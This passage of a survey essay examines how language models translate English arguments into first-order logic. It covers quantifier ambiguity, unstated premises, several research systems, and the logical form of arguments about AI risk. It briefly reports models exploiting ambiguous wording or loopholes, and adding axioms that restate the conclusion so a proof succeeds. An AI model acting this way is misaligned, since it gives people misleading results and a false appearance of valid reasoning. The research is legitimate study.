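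Small models are poor at spotting these errors in long sentences. Clark and Katz took 1,000 correct formulas and 1,000 that differed from a correct one by a single edit, such as a swapped quantifier or a reversed condition. The best of three small models accepted 99% of the correct formulas but rejected only 50% of the wrong ones. A majority vote of the three rejected only 27% of the wrong formulas. The grammar-based checker classified all 2,000 correctly, with the help of separate interpretation rules that Clark and Katz gave it for each dataset. For example, "the cat" is a name for a particular thing in one dataset, while "cat" is a predicate in another.

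*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* describes another check, in which a model compares each quantifier with world knowledge and corrects statements such as "all animals are mammals". This suits a system meant to produce true explanations, but it could hide a mistake in a system that checks someone else's argument. A faithful translation has to keep the false statement if the argument's author actually wrote it.

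### Generics, "most" and "likely"

Neither ∀ nor ∃ is the right choice for "birds can fly", because the sentence is a generic, a generalization about a kind of thing, or its members, without a quantifier word. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that English can express generics with a plural ("potatoes contain vitamin C"), with "a potato", with "the potato", or with "potato" used for a substance. The subject alone does not show whether a sentence is generic. "Birds are outside my tent" has the same subject as "birds can fly" but is about particular birds.

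Generics tolerate exceptions, so people accept "birds can fly" although they know that penguins can't. The formula with ∀ is too strong, because a single penguin makes it false. If the text also says that penguins are birds that can't fly and that Pip is a penguin, the formula contradicts the other premises and a prover can derive anything. The formula with ∃ is too weak, because it would be true even if only one bird could fly.

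Linguists disagree about what generics mean. According to *MGen* (2025), the standard view is that they contain an unpronounced quantifier that works much like "usually". The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie argues instead that they express a basic kind of default generalization. Neither account equates generics with ∀ or ∃. *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024) tested how strong generics are by adding different quantifiers to sentences and recording which one made the stated property easiest for a language model to predict. The results fit the view that most generics describe a majority.

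A translator could therefore read "birds can fly" as "most birds can fly", but logicians have proved that no formula built from ∀, ∃ and the connectives means "most" in general. With exactly five birds, one can write that at least three different birds can fly. No single formula does this for every number of birds. (First-order logic can describe sets and numbers with enough background axioms, and "most" is definable there, but translation pipelines rarely include such a theory.)

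Replacing "most" with "all" can turn a bad argument into a valid one:

Most surgeons in the town are cyclists. Most cyclists in the town are students. Therefore most surgeons in the town are students.

If the town has three surgeons, two of whom cycle, and 100 other cyclists who are all students, the premises are true whether or not any surgeon is a student. Replacing "most" with "all" gives the argument the same form as the one about squares and shapes, so Prover9 will prove it. Replacing "most" with "some" can instead make a valid argument invalid. If most surgeons cycle and most swim, at least one does both, because two majorities of the same group must overlap. This no longer follows if only some cycle and some swim.

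"Usually" and "likely" raise the same difficulty, but they express probabilities rather than majorities. Suppose each of an argument's five steps has a probability of 0.8 given the steps before it. The probability that all five hold is about 0.33. But if a model translates each step as an ordinary if-then statement, the conclusion follows with certainty from the starting point.

People also withdraw default conclusions when they learn more, which first-order logic doesn't allow. Someone who hears only that Pip is a bird will assume that Pip can fly, and will drop the assumption on hearing that Pip is a penguin. In first-order logic, anything that follows from a set of premises still follows when one adds to them. A translator can get round this by making the exceptions explicit:

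∀x ((Bird(x) ∧ ¬Exception(x)) → CanFly(x))

A proof that Pip can fly then needs the premise ¬Exception(Pip), so a reader can see and question the assumption that Pip is a normal case. This formula is still weaker than the English, since it would be true if every bird were an exception, but it doesn't contradict the facts about penguins.

### Flagging the ambiguity or choosing silently

Arguably, none of this is a fault of translation, because the ambiguity is in the English. Translation could even help the reader by forcing someone to notice it. The audit supports this view to some extent. Few people would ask whether "some pets" means one or two until they had to write the formula, and FOLIO's annotators had written it both ways.

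Many pipelines don't show that a sentence had more than one possible reading. In their prompt for NL2Logic, Putra and colleagues map "a", "some" and "at least one" to "there exists", so a model that follows it will translate "A turtle has a shell" as a statement about one turtle. They also tell the model to rephrase any ambiguous sentence so that the next step can classify it. The output format has room for only one quantifier and no place to record another reading.

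Without special prompting, older models usually gave only one reading of an ambiguous sentence. In *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs*, Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme (2023) tested models on five kinds of ambiguity, with 200 examples of each. The test sentences included "every cow saw a dog" and "a cow saw every dog". The prompts showed how to translate the parts of such sentences but contained no ambiguous examples. GPT-3.5 almost always gave the reading of "every cow saw a dog" in which the cows may have seen different dogs. The five most probable outputs of the other models almost never included both readings, and most of the five were variations on one formula. When the prompt contained examples of both readings, some models did much better and produced the readings in roughly the same proportions as the prompt.

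Newer models probably notice more ambiguities. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) found that larger and more capable models tended to give more of the correct answers to questions that had several. But a model may notice a second reading without reporting it. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes models as often giving a single answer without acknowledging the alternatives. More worryingly, *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) reports that models can recognise an ambiguity and sometimes exploit it. In one scenario, the model is a tax agent that must decide how much to pay under a law that can be bracketed in two ways. A model told to find a proof has a similar incentive to pick whichever reading makes the proof work.

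The audit's prompt instructs the judge to label ambiguous sentences as ambiguous when it answers "?", but Brunello and colleagues do not report how many of the ambiguous entries received that label. It therefore remains unclear how reliably current models flag ambiguity.

*Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) had models turn statements about business procedures into strict rules and told them to ask a question whenever a statement was unclear. The researchers included sentences with words such as "sometimes" and "may", and graded whether each question addressed the actual problem. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* proposes giving several answers at once, each with the interpretation it assumes.

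For first-order logic, a solver can help to phrase the question. A pipeline could use Z3, as CLOVER does, to find a situation in which two candidate formulas differ in truth value. Instead of asking the model about that situation, it could ask the person who wrote the text: "Ana has read only *Emma* and Ben has read only *Dune*. Is it true that every student read a book?" This works only if both readings are among the candidates, so the model has to produce both or a grammar has to supply the missing one.

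If nobody can ask the author, the prover can test every combination of readings. Six ambiguous sentences with two readings each give 64 versions of an argument, which a prover can usually check quickly if the argument is short. If the conclusion follows in all of them, the reader doesn't need to settle the ambiguities. If it follows in only some, comparing the versions shows which ambiguities affect whether it follows.

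## Premises the text leaves unstated

Even when every sentence has one clear reading and a faithful translation, a prover can fail to confirm an argument that nobody would dispute. Take this example about two dogs, adapted from *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (Lalwani, Kim and colleagues, 2025):

Rex and Bella are fighting in a field. Therefore Rex and Bella are outside.

In formulas:

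Fighting(Rex, Bella) ∧ InField(Rex) ∧ InField(Bella)

Therefore: Outside(Rex) ∧ Outside(Bella)

The formulas match the English, but Prover9 can prove neither the conclusion nor its negation, so the verdict is Unknown. InField and Outside are unrelated symbols, and nothing rules out a situation in which the dogs are in a field but not outside. Readers supply the connection without noticing:

∀x (InField(x) → Outside(x))

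The proof is easy with this background axiom. But the axiom isn't in the text, and it isn't strictly true, because some playing fields are under a roof.

An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion, and abduction is the search for premises that would make a conclusion follow. Most everyday arguments are enthymemes, partly because people apply a looser standard than a prover does. *Commonsense on Demand* (Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr, 2025) describes one definition under which a statement follows from a text if a typical reader would infer that it is likely true. A prover requires the statement to be true in every situation in which the premises are true.

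### How often a premise is missing

Vishwanadha and colleagues counted failures on FOLIO problems, using the three kinds of failure from the LINC paper and a fourth for other wrong translations. They compared two pipelines based on GPT-3.5 with two small models they had trained themselves.

| System | Unstated information missing | Stated information lost or wrong | Syntax error | Other wrong translation |
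|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM with GPT-3.5 | 18 | 20 | 84 | 4 |
| LINC with GPT-3.5 | 22 | 13 | 36 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 10 | 15 | 14 | 9 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, trained | 13 | 20 | 14 | 1 |

Depending on the system, 14% to 31% of failures occurred because the translation omitted information that the text leaves unstated. The share rises to 29% to 61% when syntax errors, which newer methods have largely eliminated, are excluded. The trained models had fewer of these omissions, but they sometimes added information that didn't belong.

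The translator's own choices create some of these gaps. In the problem about Harry and "Walden", GPT-4 applied the rule about reading only to people, which made it necessary to state that Harry is a person.

Brunello and colleagues instead audited FOLIO's original formulas. Z3's verdict on them differed from the label 18% of the time, mostly because the formulas were wrong. Brunello and colleagues attribute 2% to background knowledge that the text doesn't state and that a reader may or may not be entitled to assume. This is presumably 2% of all 202 conclusions, or about four, since 2% of the roughly 36 mismatches would be less than one.

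The figure is low because FOLIO's reviewers had already filled many such gaps. In ProofWriter and ProverQA, the English comes from the formulas, so the text states everything a proof needs. That makes them fair tests of logical reasoning but weak evidence of how often ordinary texts leave out a premise.

For *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic*, Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues (2026) found few suitable datasets of problems with missing premises, so they altered existing ones. Annotators replaced phrases in 108 FOLIO problems with equivalent ones, such as "NBA player" with "pro basketball player", so that each problem needed at least one new rule. The researchers also removed rules from PrOntoQA and withheld the rules of kinship from CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships. SatLM, which passes the formulas to a solver without adding premises,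 then scored 43% on FOLIO and 50% on the other two. This was no better than guessing, because the only possible answers were True and False.

Models seem to be good at noticing that a premise is missing, but supplying the right one is harder. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) gave models axioms in OWL, a formal language for describing categories and the relations between them, and tested whether they could tell if the axioms were enough to derive a conclusion. The F1 score was about 0.93, whether one axiom was missing or four.

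### Adding knowledge before the proof

NL2FOL, the system of Lalwani and colleagues, looks for missing links before it runs a solver. They built it to detect fallacies, so it has to accept arguments with harmless gaps and reject those with bad reasoning. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the text into a premise and a conclusion.
2. It lists the things the text mentions and the predicates that describe them, and works out how the things are related (for example, that a man is one of the people).
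3. For each pair of predicates, a model judges whether one implies the other. If so, the system adds an if-then axiom.
4. The language model combines the axioms, the premise and the conclusion into one formula.
5. An SMT solver tests whether the formula can be false. If it can, the system classifies the argument as a fallacy, and the model explains the solver's counterexample in English.

The fallacies came from quiz websites and from news articles about climate change. The valid arguments were pairs of sentences about photographs, and annotators had judged that one sentence in each pair follows from the other. Each test contained equal numbers of fallacies and valid arguments. The table shows the effect of the added axioms.

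| Test and method | Fallacies detected | Valid arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz fallacies, no added axioms | 88% | 20% |
| Quiz fallacies, with added axioms | 82% | 74% |
| Climate fallacies, no added axioms | 94% | 20% |
| Climate fallacies, with added axioms | 80% | 80% |

(The last column follows from the reported accuracy and the equal group sizes.)

Without added axioms, the solver rejected four out of five valid arguments. This rate is a better guide than FOLIO to how often everyday inferences depend on unstated premises. The axioms fixed most of the wrongly rejected arguments but also let more fallacies pass as valid. Among the climate examples, the share of fallacies that passed rose from 6% to 20%.

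GPT-4o without a solver was right on 96% of the quiz test but only 70% of the climate test, where NL2FOL reached 80%. Lalwani and colleagues suspect that the quiz data was in models' training data. Neither test contains valid arguments about climate change, so they don't measure how well the system separates good and bad arguments on the same subject.

Experts in logic reviewed 100 of NL2FOL's errors and traced 54 to the step that adds background knowledge. The argument about the dogs was one of these, because the model didn't infer that being in a field implies being outside. The system also missed that a woman who sits on a park bench is in a park. That rule has two conditions, that she is sitting on something and that it is a park bench, but NL2FOL only compares predicates two at a time.

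Some of its correct verdicts rest on false axioms. For "A woman is standing at a podium. Thus, a person is at a podium", it added:

∀f ∀e ∀d (StandingAt(d, e) → At(f, e))

The intended rule is that anyone standing at a thing is at that thing. But the formula uses different variables, d and f, for the one who stands and the one who is there, so it means that if anyone stands at a podium, everything is at that podium. The paper lists this case as a success. In another case, the system added that every baseball player is playing baseball.

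Noble, Blanck and Wijnholds (2025), in *In the Mood for Inference*, tried a simpler method. They had Zephyr, a small open model, write formulas for a premise, a hypothesis and any relevant world knowledge, and gave them all to Prover9. On a test that depended on how the meanings of words are related, the added knowledge raised the share of entailments that Prover9 found from 1.5% to 65.3%, but lowered the share of non-entailments it recognised from 100% to 34.8%. The average of the two rates stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing. The additions made Prover9 more likely to find a proof, whether or not the hypothesis followed.

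On sentences that make comparisons, Prover9 with the added knowledge got every entailment right and every non-entailment wrong. Results on four other tests were mixed, and on the negation test, for instance, the additions changed almost nothing. These figures exclude problems on which Prover9 reported an error. The climate fallacies that passed as valid show the same trade-off with GPT-4o, although larger models would surely write better formulas.

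### Adding a rule when the proof fails

ARGOS, the system of Cotnareanu and colleagues, adds knowledge only when it can't reach an answer, one rule at a time. It works in propositional logic, which has connectives but no quantifiers, so the researchers first replace each general rule with its instances for the things named in the problem. The system then repeats these steps:

1. A solver checks whether the premises settle the claim. If they don't, it returns a list of the simple facts that the premises imply.
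2. A language model reasons about the claim five times in English. If it is confident enough in the majority answer, the system accepts that answer. The required confidence falls with each round.
3. Otherwise, the system picks one or two facts from the solver's list, starting with those about the things that come up most, and has the model complete a rule of the form "these facts imply …".
4. The model scores the rule for common sense and for relevance. The system adds the first rule that passes both tests and starts again.

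The researchers illustrate this with a passage from a children's reading exercise, which mentions that an arctic fox's coat turns white in winter. The claim to check is that the coat turns white "because white absorbs the sun and is warmer". The premises leave this open, and ARGOS might add these rules:

TurnsWhite(fox, winter) → Reflects(fox, sun)

Reflects(fox, sun) → ¬Absorbs(fox, sun)

(¬Absorbs(fox, sun) ∧ TurnsWhite(fox, winter)) → ¬Absorbs(white, sun)

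The last rule contradicts part of the claim, so the verdict is False. The rule is also strange because it derives a fact about the colour white from a fact about one fox. The translation of the claim also omits the word "because".

The table shows accuracy with Llama 3 8B. QUAIL is a set of reading-comprehension questions.

| Dataset | Solver with nothing added | Vote over 20 chains of thought | ARGOS | ARGOS using only the solver's verdicts |
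|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO, altered | 43% | 71% | 81% | 59% |
| CLUTRR, no kinship rules | 50% | 69% | 76% | 72% |
| PrOntoQA, rules removed | 50% | 95% | 97% | not reported |
| QUAIL | 53% | 68% | 82% | not reported |

The added rules help, but on FOLIO much of the accuracy depends on the model's own reasoning about the expanded problem, which comes without a formal proof. On CLUTRR, where a few kinship rules are enough, the solver alone is nearly as accurate.

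These tests started from correct formulas. With machine translations, including failed ones, accuracy fell from 80% to 78% on FOLIO and from 82% to 73% on QUAIL. Every problem also had the answer True or False, which is a more serious limitation for checking arguments because ARGOS was never tested on identifying when a conclusion doesn't follow. It keeps adding rules until it reaches an answer or runs out of options.

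### Chains from premise to claim

In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, Feng and Hunter (2026) have a model write the intermediate steps in English. Given a premise and a claim, DeepSeek v3.2 writes one to three short statements that lead from one to the other. A parser turns each sentence into a graph of its concepts and relations, and a program converts the graphs into propositional formulas. An embedding model then finds parts of the formulas that are similar in meaning, and the system replaces them with the same symbol. Finally, a solver checks whether the claim follows.

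The matching step solves the problem of synonyms, but it also treats "a tiger is walking" and "a tiger is moving" as the same statement. This correctly allows a proof that a walking tiger is moving, and wrongly allows a proof that a moving tiger is walking.

Feng and Hunter tested the pipeline on short stories with a missing event and on everyday arguments with a missing premise. The table covers 250 items from each dataset for which the right answer was that the claim followed, and shows how often the solver reached that answer.

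| Added premises | Stories | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| The dataset's own | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| One step from the model | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| Two steps | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| Three steps | 71.6% | 56.0% |

The dataset's own missing premise hardly helped, while the model's steps helped a lot. This may be because the model had been told to write a chain ending at the claim. It was also told not to repeat the claim, but its final step is likely to be close enough to count as a match. Longer chains also offer more chances of a match.

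In a test with equal numbers of helpful and unhelpful chains, the best F1 scores for "follows" with three steps were 0.67 on the stories and 0.58 on the arguments. Always answering "follows" would score 0.67. The scores for "does not follow" were somewhat higher, at 0.75 and 0.72.

One of the stories shows why strict entailment may be the wrong goal here. Jane, a piano teacher, spent the morning drinking coffee and reading a book. The missing event is that none of her students had a lesson that day. This explains how she had the time, but it doesn't entail that she spent it reading.

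### The premise that makes any argument valid

Feng and Hunter introduce their subject with the argument that you should take an umbrella because the weather report predicts rain. If r stands for the premise and u for the conclusion, adding r → u makes the argument valid.

Any argument becomes valid if we add the premise that its conclusion follows from its other premises. Let P stand for all the original premises together and C for the conclusion. The added premise is P → C, and P and P → C entail C. In one of the fallacies that Lalwani and colleagues discuss, the speaker has met one tall man who loved cheese and concludes that all tall people like it. The argument becomes valid with the premise "If one tall man loves cheese, then all tall people like it."

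The bridging premise P → C is also the weakest one that makes the argument valid. If P and another premise A together entail C, then A alone entails P → C, because in any situation where A is true, either P is false, which makes P → C true automatically, or P and C are both true. Every other repair therefore assumes at least as much as the bridging premise, so a system designed to add the weakest sufficient premise will choose P → C, which doesn't explain why C follows from P.

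In the dog example, the bridging premise is that if Rex and Bella are fighting in a field, they are outside. Judging whether this is true is the same task as judging the original argument. The general rule that anything in a field is outside is a stronger claim, but a reader can test it on other cases, such as a football field under a roof.

An added premise isn't legitimate just because it is general. In another of NL2FOL's examples, the premise is that a boy on a bridge is jumping on a skateboard, and the conclusion is that he is doing a skateboarding trick. The system added an axiom that anyone who jumps on the skateboard does the trick, which merely extends the argument's own inference to everyone. Lalwani and colleagues count the argument as valid, but a boy could jump on a skateboard to get to school without doing a trick.

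Writing down an unstated premise can be useful, because it gives the reader a specific sentence to accept or reject. It is harmful for a system to add the premise silently and report only that the argument is valid. If a system can add premises freely, readers learn almost nothing about the original argument from that verdict. They need to know whether the added premises are true and whether the author was relying on them.

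### Separating legitimate additions from invented ones

Researchers have used or suggested several tests for added premises. The table shows the result of applying four of these tests to the bridging premise, assuming that the argument isn't already valid and its premises are consistent.

| Test | Does it reject "if the premises, then the conclusion"? |
|---|---|
| Is the addition plausible? | only if the argument already seems implausible |
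| Is it consistent with the premises? | only if the premises contradict the conclusion |
| Is it the weakest addition that works? | never |
| Does the proof use it? | never |

Of these tests, only plausibility concerns whether the addition is true, but it usually depends on a language model's judgement. Cotnareanu and colleagues reviewed 50 of ARGOS's proposed rules for FOLIO and found that its common-sense filter had classified 76% of them correctly, and its relevance filter 91%. The common-sense filter prompts the model to say whether a rule seems contradictory and accepts the rule if the probability of "no" is above 0.3, so a rule can pass even when the model considers "yes" more likely. Removing both filters lowered accuracy on FOLIO only from 81% to 79%, which suggests that accuracy is a poor way to detect bad rules.

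Jayaweera and colleagues measured the quality of added premises on a larger scale, but without a prover. They had two open models write a common-sense statement in English for each of 4,000 pairs of sentences, then judge how the sentences were related. Half the pairs were about photographs, and the rest came from a dataset designed to be difficult for models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how helpful each statement was, and any statement rated below 9 out of 10 counted as wrong. The last two columns show accuracy on neutral pairs, in which one sentence neither supports nor contradicts the other.

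| Model and dataset | Statements rated wrong | Neutral pairs correct without the statement | Neutral pairs correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, photographs | 56% | 57% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, difficult pairs | 62% | 51% | 37% |
| gpt-oss-120b, photographs | 36% | 96% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-120b, difficult pairs | 43% | 76% | 43% |

These error rates include true statements that don't help, as well as false ones. The fall in accuracy on neutral pairs is better evidence of harm. In one case, a woman is helping a girl with an experiment. The model wrote that a mother is typically a woman who helps her child, then concluded that the woman is the girl's mother.

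Using only the highly rated statements avoided most of this damage and gave the best overall accuracy. But the judge had access to the correct answer when it rated them, and that answer isn't available when checking a new argument.

A solver can test consistency without relying on a model's judgement. Cotnareanu and colleagues prove that if the premises are consistent with all of common sense, the verdict can't depend on which pieces of it the system adds. If one set of additions proved the claim and another disproved it, the two sets together would contradict the premises.

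The condition often fails. In one FOLIO problem, Fido is either a Bengal tiger or a cat, but a model asked about Fido without context will answer that he is a dog. Common sense also consists largely of rules with exceptions, such as "birds can fly", which contradict each other when translated as strict rules. A consistency test catches some of these clashes, but not a false premise that fits the text, such as the one about tall people and cheese.

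Limiting the size of an added premise can also exclude premises that an argument needs. ARGOS allows at most two conditions in a rule. NL2FOL allows only one, which is why it missed the premise needed in the example of the woman in the park.

Checking which added premises a proof uses is helpful mainly because it leaves a person fewer formulas to read. It can't distinguish a good premise from an invented one, because a proof can depend on either. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5 added axioms that simply stated the conclusion, and even those would pass this check.

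ARGOS has another safeguard, although its makers chose the design for simplicity. When the model completes a rule, it sees the facts it should start from but not the claim, so it can't easily invent a rule that links the two. Cotnareanu and colleagues checked the added rules against the full rules of kinship in CLUTRR and found that none had changed the correct answer to a problem. Kinship is an unusually favourable case, because its rules have few exceptions. The system as a whole still made mistakes. With Llama 3 70B, it corrected 112 answers that a vote over chains of thought had got wrong, but it also made 35 correct answers wrong.

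NL2FOL and Feng and Hunter's pipeline use the conclusion when they look for missing premises, as did Jayaweera and colleagues. Such a system could also look for premises that support the opposite conclusion. Feng and Hunter already prompt for something similar, an unhelpful chain that must lead to a statement that contradicts the claim or is neutral towards it. If the model can support both conclusions with equally plausible premises, the text doesn't settle the question.

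Whatever tests a system uses, it can keep the premises it adds separate from the translation. Brunello and colleagues' corrected version of FOLIO stores any missing background knowledge as a formula in a separate field. A pipeline that did the same could run the prover with and without each added premise and show the reader which ones the verdict depends on.

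## Applying the results to arguments about AI risk

No published study appears to have measured how accurately language models translate arguments about AI risk into first-order logic. Researchers have used models to extract premises from such arguments and turn them into diagrams with probabilities, but they did not pass the results to a theorem prover. Any estimate of accuracy is therefore an inference from tests on other kinds of text and from what translating these arguments would require.

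### A two-premise argument

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, organise their analysis of AI risk around two premises. With the conclusion spelled out, the argument is:

AI systems will become extremely powerful. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. Therefore AI systems will destroy humanity.

"AI systems" comes without a quantifier word and may be a generic, like "birds" in "birds can fly", but a first-order formula needs something more definite. Leaving time aside for now, take the predicates AI(x), Powerful(x) for "x becomes extremely powerful" and Destroys(x) for "x destroys humanity". The first premise could be either of these:

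Every AI system: ∀x (AI(x) → Powerful(x))

Some AI system: ∃x (AI(x) ∧ Powerful(x))

The second premise offers the same choice:

Every AI system: ∀x (AI(x) → (Powerful(x) → Destroys(x)))

Some AI system: ∃x (AI(x) ∧ (Powerful(x) → Destroys(x)))

The table shows which conclusions follow from each combination.

| First premise | Second premise | "Some AI system destroys humanity" | "Every AI system destroys humanity" |
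|---|---|---|---|
| every | every | only if AI systems exist | follows |
| some | every | follows | does not follow |
| every | some | follows | does not follow |
| some | some | does not follow | does not follow |

When both premises are about every AI system, they are true in a world that contains only a chair, because that world has no AI system that could be an exception. Nothing destroys humanity in that world, so to prove that some AI system does, the prover needs the extra premise ∃x AI(x), which no reader would think to state. The conclusion that every AI system destroys humanity follows without this premise, but it is also true in the world with only a chair, so it doesn't imply that humanity is in any danger.

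When both premises are about some AI system, the argument fails because they may be about different systems. Suppose there are two systems, one powerful and one weak, and both are harmless. The powerful one makes the first premise true, and the weak one makes the second true because the "if" part is false of it.

A translator can also avoid the choice by treating each clause as a unit. Let p stand for "AI systems become extremely powerful" and h for "AI systems destroy humanity":

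p

p → h

Therefore: h

This argument is valid whatever p and h mean, as long as p means the same thing in both premises. A reader might accept the first premise because at least one system will probably become extremely powerful, but accept the second while imagining a world full of such systems. The "if" part of the second premise then needs its own letter, q, and h does not follow from p and q → h. If the translation uses p in both premises, the formulas don't show this change in meaning.

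### Choosing between valid readings

A prover will find several of these versions valid even though they make very different claims, so validity cannot show which version the text expresses. If the first premise is about every AI system, it means that chess programs and spam filters will become extremely powerful, which hardly anyone believes. If it is about some AI system, it requires only one to become so. If the second premise is about every AI system, a single powerful but harmless one makes it false.

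Cappelen and colleagues describe four "survival stories", and in each one a premise fails. In the first, scientific barriers keep AI systems from becoming extremely powerful, and in the second, a ban on research does. In the other two, extremely powerful systems exist, but either their goals keep them from destroying humanity or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

A good translation of each premise should therefore be false in the stories where that premise fails, and if it is false, that should be a reason to expect survival. A single weak chess program makes "every AI system becomes extremely powerful" false but gives no reason to expect survival. "Some AI system becomes extremely powerful" is false only if no system ever does, as in the stories about barriers and bans.

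Neither reading of the second premise passes this test. The one about every AI system is false if a single powerful system is harmless, even if another destroys humanity. The one about some AI system is false only if every AI system becomes powerful and none destroys humanity, which is far more than survival requires. A third reading does better:

(∃x (AI(x) ∧ Powerful(x))) → (∃y (AI(y) ∧ Destroys(y)))

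This reading means that if any AI system becomes extremely powerful, then some AI system will destroy humanity. It is false exactly when at least one system becomes extremely powerful and none destroys humanity, as in the last two stories. Combined with the "some" reading of the first premise, it makes the argument valid without an extra premise. A model that translates one sentence at a time is unlikely to find this reading, because the evidence for it is in the taxonomy.

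Even this version misses a case that the paper discusses. Millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities might come to control much of the economy and many weapons, and competition with them might destroy humanity. No single system would then be extremely powerful or destroy humanity, so both parts of the formula could be false even though the English sentences are true. To cover this case, the vocabulary must include groups of AI systems as well as individual ones.

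The vocabulary also has to follow the paper's definitions. Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as destroyed if it goes extinct, if its population falls drastically over thousands of years, or if people can no longer make meaningful choices. Humanity still survives if AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of autonomy in their personal lives. "Extremely powerful" means having the capabilities needed to threaten survival in this sense. A model given only the two premises would probably label Destroys(x) as "x kills all humans", and the proof would still succeed.

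### What "until" and "will" require

In its fuller wording, the first premise is that AI systems will continue to improve until they become extremely powerful. One way to express this is to treat times as things. Let Before(s, t) mean that time s is earlier than time t, Improving(t) that AI systems are improving at t, and PowerfulAt(t) that some AI system is extremely powerful at t:

∃t (Before(now, t) ∧ PowerfulAt(t) ∧ ∀s ((Before(now, s) ∧ Before(s, t)) → Improving(s)))

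Read literally, the premise that AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful means that they will be extremely powerful at some future time and will be improving at every moment before then. This is false if progress stalls for a year and then resumes, though few readers would see a stall as refuting the premise. A translator has to decide whether to keep the literal meaning of "until" or weaken it to "eventually".

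If DestroyedAt(u) means that AI systems have destroyed humanity by time u, the second premise becomes:

∀t (PowerfulAt(t) → ∃u (Before(t, u) ∧ DestroyedAt(u)))

To prove that the destruction is in the future, a prover also needs a background axiom that if r is before s and s is before t, then r is before t. FOLIO scores are weak evidence of how well models handle any of this, because FOLIO's annotators ignored tense.

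"Will" also needs a time limit. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. They respond to some doubts about technical progress, such as a shortage of human-written training data, by pointing out that these may matter more for the coming decades than for millennia. The first premise is therefore much easier to defend over 3,000 years than over 30. But a deadline in the first premise doesn't carry over to the conclusion, because AI systems could become extremely powerful within 3,000 years and destroy humanity only after that. An argument for destruction within 3,000 years needs a deadline in the second premise too.

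Finally, "will" sounds certain, but the paper treats the survival stories as four layers of protection and estimates how likely each is to work if the earlier ones have failed. If every layer had an even chance, for example, the probability of destruction would be 1/16. First-order logic can't express these probabilities directly, but validity still constrains them, because the conclusion of a valid argument is at least as probable as all its premises being true together. Someone who gives the first premise a probability of 0.8, and the second 0.5 if the first is true, must give the conclusion at least 0.4.

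### From sentences to whole arguments

Real arguments usually have more than two premises. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI. The median chain of reasoning had five premises, or six sentences including the conclusion, and the longest chains had 15 premises.

The table extends the earlier calculation, which assumes that errors are independent and raises the accuracy per sentence to the power of the number of sentences. It uses o3-mini's scores of 94% on the Grade Grinder sentences and 80% on FOLIO.

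| Sentences in the argument | All correct at 94% per sentence | All correct at 80% per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83% | 51% |
| 6 | 69% | 26% |
| 12 | 48% | 7% |

The true figures may be higher, because errors tend to cluster in difficult arguments. If a model translated 94% of arguments perfectly and got every sentence of the others wrong, its accuracy would be 94% both per sentence and per argument. If it had the same per-sentence accuracy but never made more than one error in a six-sentence argument, 36% of arguments would contain an error and 64% would be fully correct. Assuming that errors are independent gives 69%, close to the bottom of this range.

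There are other reasons to expect better results. Some of o3-mini's apparent errors on FOLIO were faults in the reference translations, and much stronger models are now available. Also, an error in a premise that the proof doesn't need doesn't affect the verdict.

However, those test scores may overstate how well models would translate arguments about AI risk. The test sentences were mostly short, and the models received the right predicates. Someone who starts with an essay on AI risk has to choose the predicates, find the unstated premises, and represent time and probability. Scoring each sentence separately also misses predicate drift, where the same concept becomes Powerful in one premise and Superintelligent in the next. The errors may also be systematic, because a user who has a model revise its translation until a proof succeeds will tend to keep the mistakes that help the proof.

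### Reconstructing debate arguments with a solver

The closest test of whole arguments is on debates about other subjects. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, built a system called GAAR that turns prose into a list of premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model looks for fallacies in the text.
2. It writes out the premises, including unstated ones, and the conclusion.
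3. It translates them into first-order logic, with a key that explains each symbol.
4. A solver checks whether the argument is valid. If it isn't, the model revises the premises. If it is, the program removes any premise that no proof uses.
5. The model translates the formulas back into English.
6. A model acting as a judge compares the result with the original text. It looks for inaccurate, missing and unnecessary premises, and sends the argument back for revision if it finds any.

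(The system skips the validity check for arguments that contain a formal fallacy, since these are invalid by definition.)

The researchers ran GAAR on 3,175 arguments from debating handbooks, newspaper columns and other sources, more than half of them written by language models. The arguments averaged about 270 words and eight premises, and 41% of the premises were unstated. The table compares GAAR with models that received only a prompt and an older version of the system. The last column shows how often, excluding ties, a judge found the other method's reconstruction more faithful than GAAR's. A value of 50% would mean that the judge favored neither method.

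| Method | Valid reconstructions | Preferred to GAAR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 39.2% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 51.7% | 46.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 60.8% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.2, maximum reasoning | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| Older system | 100% | 21.4% |
| GAAR, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | – |

The solver clearly helps with validity, though a score of 100% is close to guaranteed when the system keeps revising until its output passes the solver's check. On faithfulness, GAAR was only slightly ahead of the best models that were given just a prompt. The older system also had perfect validity but lost most of the faithfulness comparisons, so validity is a poor indicator of faithfulness here.

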